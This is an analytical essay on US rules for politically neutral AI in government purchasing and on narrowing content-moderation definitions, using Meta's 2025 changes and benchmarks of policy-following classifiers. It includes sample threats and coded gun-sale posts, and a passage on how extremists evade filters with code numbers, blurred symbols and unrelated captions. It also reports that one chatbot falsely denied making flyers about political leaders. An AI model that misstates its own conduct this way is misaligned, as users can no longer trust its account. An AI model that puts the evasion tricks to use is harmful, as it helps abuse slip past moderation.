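President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires political neutrality in the language models the US government buys. Under its two principles, models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must be neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

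The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of a dogma, as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. An official who tested only for DEI would miss a model that leaned the other way, whereas paired requests would detect a lean in either direction.

In a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the director of the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. At a minimum, they must request the vendor's usage policy, a technical description of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased replies. Vendors that refuse to correct a violation can lose the contract.

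Agencies may also ask for other information, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. Agencies can also ask what content the vendor's filters restrict and whether a reseller has added its own filters. An agency could therefore learn that a chatbot's violence filter blocks references to massacres, but only if it asked. The memo sets no pass mark and doesn't limit how many lawful texts a filter may block. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

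In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. She also criticizes agencies for continuing to use Grok after civil-society groups, including her own, had reported that it produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both findings can be true, because a model can write balanced essays on health policy and still invent or repeat falsehoods about history.

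The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts for many agencies. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated the neutrality principle almost word for word. The clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", a ban that could have overridden the vendor's own harm categories. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and the data company Palantir were among the firms that objected to parts of a later draft.

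The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers purchases of chatbots and other products in which a language model is a significant feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. GSA removed the ban on partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time.

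GSA didn't repeal the White House principles. Harper reports that the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon told military buyers in a memo that following the principles was mandatory, and gave them template wording for contracts. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore have to meet two different descriptions of neutrality.

Testing by the government could answer Hickok's complaint that vendors assess themselves, if outsiders can check the test. GSA's first draft allowed officials to use their own benchmarks without disclosing the questions or methods. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to train a model for the test, but it would also keep a vendor whose model failed from learning whether the questions had been fairly matched.

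## What happens when a definition is narrowed

If a paired test shows that a definition of harm covers one side's usual arguments, the company can narrow the definition. This lets lawful texts through, but usually some harmful ones too. Suppose a social network blocks "content about guns and gun organisations", and its staff rewrite the rule in four steps.

### Rewriting a gun rule

| Step | Wording | Lawful text released | Harmful text that might escape |
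|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the acts | Block threats to shoot someone, illegal offers of guns, and instructions for an attack. | "This bill bans a rifle that millions of Americans own. Tell your senator to vote no." | "Empty rifle case, $900. Serious buyers only." |
| 2. Add intent | Threats and instructions count only if the writer means to frighten or harm someone, or to help others do so. | "My ex texted me, 'I'll shoot you if you leave.' What should I do?" | "Just kidding, but nobody at the gun show will laugh when I turn up with my rifle." |
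| 3. List lawful uses | Allow news, history, fiction, political debate, hunting, sport, safety classes and licensed shops' advertisements. | "Our shop has new deer rifles in stock." | "For my novel, which door of our high school would a gunman use?" |
| 4. Add borderline examples | Give allowed and blocked examples from both sides of the gun debate. | "You'll have to pry my rifle from my cold, dead hands." | "Vote for the ban, Senator, and you'll learn about cold, dead hands." |

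Naming the prohibited acts in the definition prevents most of the wrongful blocking. The filter now allows both campaigns' statements about the gun bill, including the one that mentions Sandy Hook, along with news reports and collectors' photographs. The first harmful content it misses is the coded gun sale. An advertisement asking $900 for an empty rifle case is almost certainly for a gun, but it doesn't openly offer one. The old rule blocked it simply because it was about rifles.

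The old rule about guns also missed threats that don't mention a gun, such as "I know which train your daughter takes." If the staff write "threats to hurt someone" instead of "threats to shoot someone", the new rule allows lawful posts about guns and covers this threat too.

Intent is harder to judge. The woman who quotes her former partner's text needs the second step, because her post contains a threat she didn't make. But a filter processes only the words, and anyone can add "just kidding" to a real threat. The staff could ask what a reasonable reader would conclude rather than what the writer meant, though the filter may still lack the earlier messages that reader would need. They also have to decide what to do with ambiguous posts. Meta removes those about listed organisations. Under the same definition, a network that allowed ambiguous posts about guns would let through more lawful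 jokes and more real threats than one that removed them.

The shop's advertisement was not an illegal offer, but the filter may have flagged it because filters can't check licences. Listing shops as allowed fixes that but gives illegal sellers a reason to pose as shops. The staff can limit the exceptions, for example by excluding questions about attacking a real building from the exception for fiction, but each limit makes the rule longer.

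Borderline examples help a classifier distinguish angry political language from threats and calls for violence. The staff might allow "Senators who take NRA money have blood on their hands" and the gun-rights slogan about cold, dead hands. They might block a threat to wait outside a senator's house with a rifle and a call for someone to shoot up a gun show. If every blocked example came from one side, the classifier might flag that side's vocabulary.

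In the earlier example, 100 of the 3,000 gun posts threatened or planned violence. If the filter catches 80 of those under the new rule and wrongly flags 1% of the other 2,900, it flags 109 posts, of which 73% are harmful, compared with about 3% under the old rule. The change releases 2,871 lawful posts but also lets through 20 harmful ones. One of those 20 might come before a shooting, so the trade isn't obviously good. But if human moderators had to check all 3,000 posts flagged under the old rule, they might also have missed some of the 100 harmful ones.

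### A narrow rule that Meta applied badly

Meta already has a gun rule of this kind. Its *Restricted Goods and Services* policy bans attempts to buy, sell or trade guns and ammunition, with an exception for established shops, whose posts only people aged 21 and over can see. The policy expressly allows users to argue for changes in the law. One broader entry bans any post that "speaks positively about" instructions for 3D-printing guns, whatever the context. Under that entry, Meta could remove a post arguing that these designs are free speech but would not remove one calling for a ban on them. The general permission for advocacy might protect the free-speech post, but Meta doesn't explain which part of the policy takes precedence.

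In late 2024, Fox News reported on Bryan Mumford, who teaches gun safety in Oregon and doesn't sell guns. Meta repeatedly flagged his photographs and videos under this rule, and several of his appeals failed. Meta also restricted the account of McKenna Geer, a Paralympic shooter who had posted pictures of herself with her air rifle. Around the same time, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found more than 230 ads for guns and accessories on Meta's platforms that broke the company's rules. Many named or showed specific weapons and sent buyers to a messaging app.

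Meta's definition covered the advertisements but not Mumford's classes, so these look like classification errors. A filter that reacts to pictures of guns can make a narrow rule work much like the old broad one. Mumford's business could have lost readers for other reasons, but the flags on his posts are harder to explain that way.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta made a much larger change on January 7, 2025. It limited automatic enforcement mainly to illegal content and severe violations, and decided to rely more on users' reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that, excluding its action against large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

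Meta also loosened its hate rules, as Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* documents. The new rules leave room for insulting language and calls for exclusion "in the context of discussing political or religious topics", such as transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality. This protects people who argue that the law should recognise only two sexes, though it also protects some abuse. Meta also dropped its ban on describing women as household objects or property, although it is hard to think of a policy debate that needs such descriptions.

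FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's announcement and said it closely matched the group's recommendations. EFF supported the effort to reduce automated mistakes but objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

In April 2025, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for publishing nothing about whether it had first checked their effects on human rights. One of the Board's 17 recommendations was to assess whether reducing automatic detection would do more damage in some countries than in others, especially during armed conflicts.

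The Board wasn't asking for broad bans. In the same set of decisions, a majority agreed with Meta that two deliberately provocative videos about transender people's access to bathrooms and sport should stay up. The Board also unanimously told Meta to remove three posts that advocated violence against Muslims and immigrants during the British riots of 2024. Meta had left all three up before it loosened its rules.

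### Fewer mistakes, and fewer removals

Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts the remaining mistakes at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third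 quarter of 2025 alone.

The share of removals that were wrong fell from between 10% and 20% to roughly 10%, a much smaller improvement than the 75% drop in mistakes in the United States. The figures cover different places and perhaps different kinds of content, but they suggest that Meta made fewer mistakes largely by removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in early 2025, the fewest since 2018.

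None of these figures measures whether a rule is too broad. Meta's *Precision* (2025) reports that reviewers check a sample of removals against Meta's own policies, so removing the post about a grandfather at Anzio under the antifa rule would count as correct.

### Did harmful content increase?

Meta estimates how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms, a measure it calls prevalence. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more:

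| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The latest prevalence figure is about three times the first. Meta attributed part of the increase in 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, a later part largely to reviewer training that changed how people labelled the samples, and the rise in 2026 to "real world events". It also announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. The loosening probably caused some of the increase, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

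Narrowing a definition also changes the statistics on harm. Posts that broke the old hate rule but comply with the new one are no longer counted, so users could see more insults while the reported prevalence of hate stayed flat. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent in 2025, presumably using the company's current rule (WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*).

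The story was about a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stricter moderation. Early in 2025 the group had predicted that Meta's changes could add 277 million harmful posts a year, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. In June 2026 it published measurements of a narrower question. It had collected nearly eight million Facebook comments on posts by 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. AI models then looked for violations of Meta's current rules:

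| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The study applied the current rules to both periods and counted only comments that break them, so the looser definition can't explain the rise. If the increase is real, weaker enforcement and angrier users are the likelier causes.

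The totals are uncertain. The models flagged about 1.3% of the comments, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have made almost 80,000 mistakes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* names the models as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and GPT-4o-mini was already old. Still, such mistakes should appear in both periods, so they are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise by themselves. The change in politics might explain more of it. Trump took office two weeks after Meta's announcement, and the second period may have brought more comments and more anger. A comparison with a platform that hadn't changed its rules would have helped.

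*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence, though from a milder setting. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. If Facebook is similar, removing a filter would expose readers to more abuse without making people write more of it. Threats against politicians may well differ.

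Relying on users' reports also requires the company to act on them. ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* describes a test in which analysts anonymously reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts between January 14 and February 17, 2026. The items were linked to white supremacists, supporters of terrorist groups and sellers of extremist goods. Instagram removed 19 of them. For 20 accounts, it replied that its team could not review the report. Reporting was therefore a weak substitute for detection in these cases, though ADL chose the items and judged for itself that they broke the rules. ADL also had no matching test from before 2025, so the result doesn't show whether Instagram got worse.

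A survey of 7,000 people from groups protected by Meta's hate rules found that most felt less safe after the company weakened those rules, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened 'Hateful Conduct' Policy*. Three campaign groups wrote the survey report, and it measured how safe people felt rather than how much abuse occurred. But feeling less safe affects whether people keep taking part in political discussion.

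### Code words and unrelated captions

ADL's examples also show how people get around narrow rules. One video used the number 271,000, a code for denying the Holocaust's Jewish death toll. A clothing company blurred the SS symbols on its shirts just enough to confuse a filter. Accounts that spread Islamic State propaganda added captions to it about gardening or the plot of *Home Alone*.

A rule that names specific acts can miss harmful posts that avoid the expected words, just as Twitch's filter missed hateful comments that contained no slurs. The company can add "271,000" to its examples, but users can switch to another number. A broader rule against terrorism content wouldn't necessarily catch a gardening caption, which doesn't mention terrorism. Broad rules help most when the harmful post names the subject, as the rifle-case advertisement does.

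### Classifiers that read the rule

The staff could test all four versions of the gun rule without retraining if they used a classifier that takes the policy as input, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They could run each version on the same thousand posts in an afternoon and read every post where the results differed.

NVIDIA (2026) offers a small model of this kind, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B. Developers can have it answer at once or reason first, which takes longer. NVIDIA recommends reasoning for complex or unusual policies, but warns that performance may fall on "very specific custom safety policies". A carefully narrowed rule is likely to be very specific, so the model may apply it less accurately.

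One of NVIDIA's suggested uses is a policy to "avoid political-A but allow political-B". The letters might stand for two subjects, such as elections and local services, but they could equally stand for two parties. A customer can now silence one side by writing a one-sentence policy, without the biased set of training examples this once required.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well such models follow detailed policies. It used 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including privacy, discrimination and content moderation. Each conversation came with three policies, and the model had to list every rule in a given policy that the conversation broke, usually about six.

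The simplest policies had 16 rules on average, and the model could judge each rule separately. About half were distractors, rules on the same topic that the conversation didn't break. The next policies had about 29 rules, including exceptions that could excuse a violation and conditions that could make a permitted act a violation. The hardest had 33 rules written in invented terms, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about harm.

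The scores show how often a model listed exactly the right rules:

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version) | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, checking one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary filtering, because one wrong rule out of 29 makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 29 right only 31% of the time (0.96²⁹). A filter that only has to block or pass a text can also reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Even so, 2% is a poor score, and the gun rule after its third step has the kind of exceptions that caused the errors.

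Mistakes of this kind would affect political speech. When given separate rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker agreed. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. A filter that made this mistake would block the woman who quoted her former partner's threat. When given exceptions, models often applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, ignoring context that ruled it out. A filter that made this mistake might allow the supposed novelist's question about the high school.

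Checking one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a lot, partly because Zhang and colleagues had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. But it takes about 29 requests per text instead of one, which a platform with billions of posts might not pay for. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer also helped, mostly with the harder policies, but also cost more. A cheap first filter could pass most posts and send only the doubtful ones to the expensive model, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm.

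The researchers didn't try the test on human moderators, so nobody knows how well people would do. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Experts who checked a sample agreed with over 90% of those answers, so some answers may be wrong. Stronger models have come out since June. The results fit reasonably well with those from Bluesky, where adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging, because a model can benefit from a list of exceptions without applying each one reliably.

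Results may be worse in other languages. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that systems that handle a language or its context poorly can remove both too much and too little.

### Other remedies

A company can also reduce the damage from a broad definition without rewriting it:

| Remedy | Overbroad definitions | Classification errors | Main weakness |
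|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for topics and harms | Stop a subject from counting as a harm | Little effect | Customers can still block the topic |
| Warnings or age limits | Keep lawful text available | Make each mistake less costly | Unsuitable for threats and illegal sales |
| Published definitions | Let outsiders find the problem | Let users show that a rule doesn't cover their text | Help people evade the rule |
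| Specific reasons | Show which wording to challenge | Show what the filter misread | The stated reason may be false |
| Appeals | Little effect | Correct some mistakes | Slow, and many users don't appeal |

Separate labels would be the easiest improvement for a service like Google's, which returns politics and violence in one list. A bank could still keep its chatbot from discussing politics, but the chatbot could tell the customer that the subject is off limits instead of treating a letter to a senator as unsafe. NVIDIA's longer policies do something similar within one category by listing what a text "should not" do and what it "can" do.

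Meta puts age limits on posts by gun shops and positive product reviews of guns, so adults can read them but a 15-year-old can't. That is a reasonable compromise for a shop's advertisement, but less so for political or medical information that a 15-year-old may need. A warning screen would let readers decide whether to view the post.

Published definitions matter because people often break rules without knowing them. When Meta asked users about a rule they had broken, nearly half of those who answered said they "didn't know the rule". Clear rules can also keep lawful speakers from censoring themselves. Shooting Industry's *Wait, You Can Run That Ad?* tells gun businesses that they can't buy ads for handguns on Meta's platforms but can buy them for safety classes. An illegal seller can use the same page to learn what to leave out, so a company might reasonably publish its definitions and keep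 some of its detection methods secret.

Mumford learns very little from a notice that names only "restricted goods." He would know what to dispute if it read "this photograph appears to offer a gun for sale." Models that read policies can write such explanations with little effort, but a company should check them because they can be false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, falsely claimed that it made no flyers about political leaders. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes more specific notices for posts removed after governments reported them as illegal. These notices are useful but cover only a small part of moderation.

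EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to have a chance to explain the context. It also calls for regular audits of automated systems, especially for conflict zones and languages that companies neglect. A human who read Mumford's explanation would probably see that a class isn't a gun. An appeal would help the campaigner much less, because the statement about Sandy Hook fits Microsoft's entry on known mass shootings, and a reviewer who followed that entry would uphold the block.
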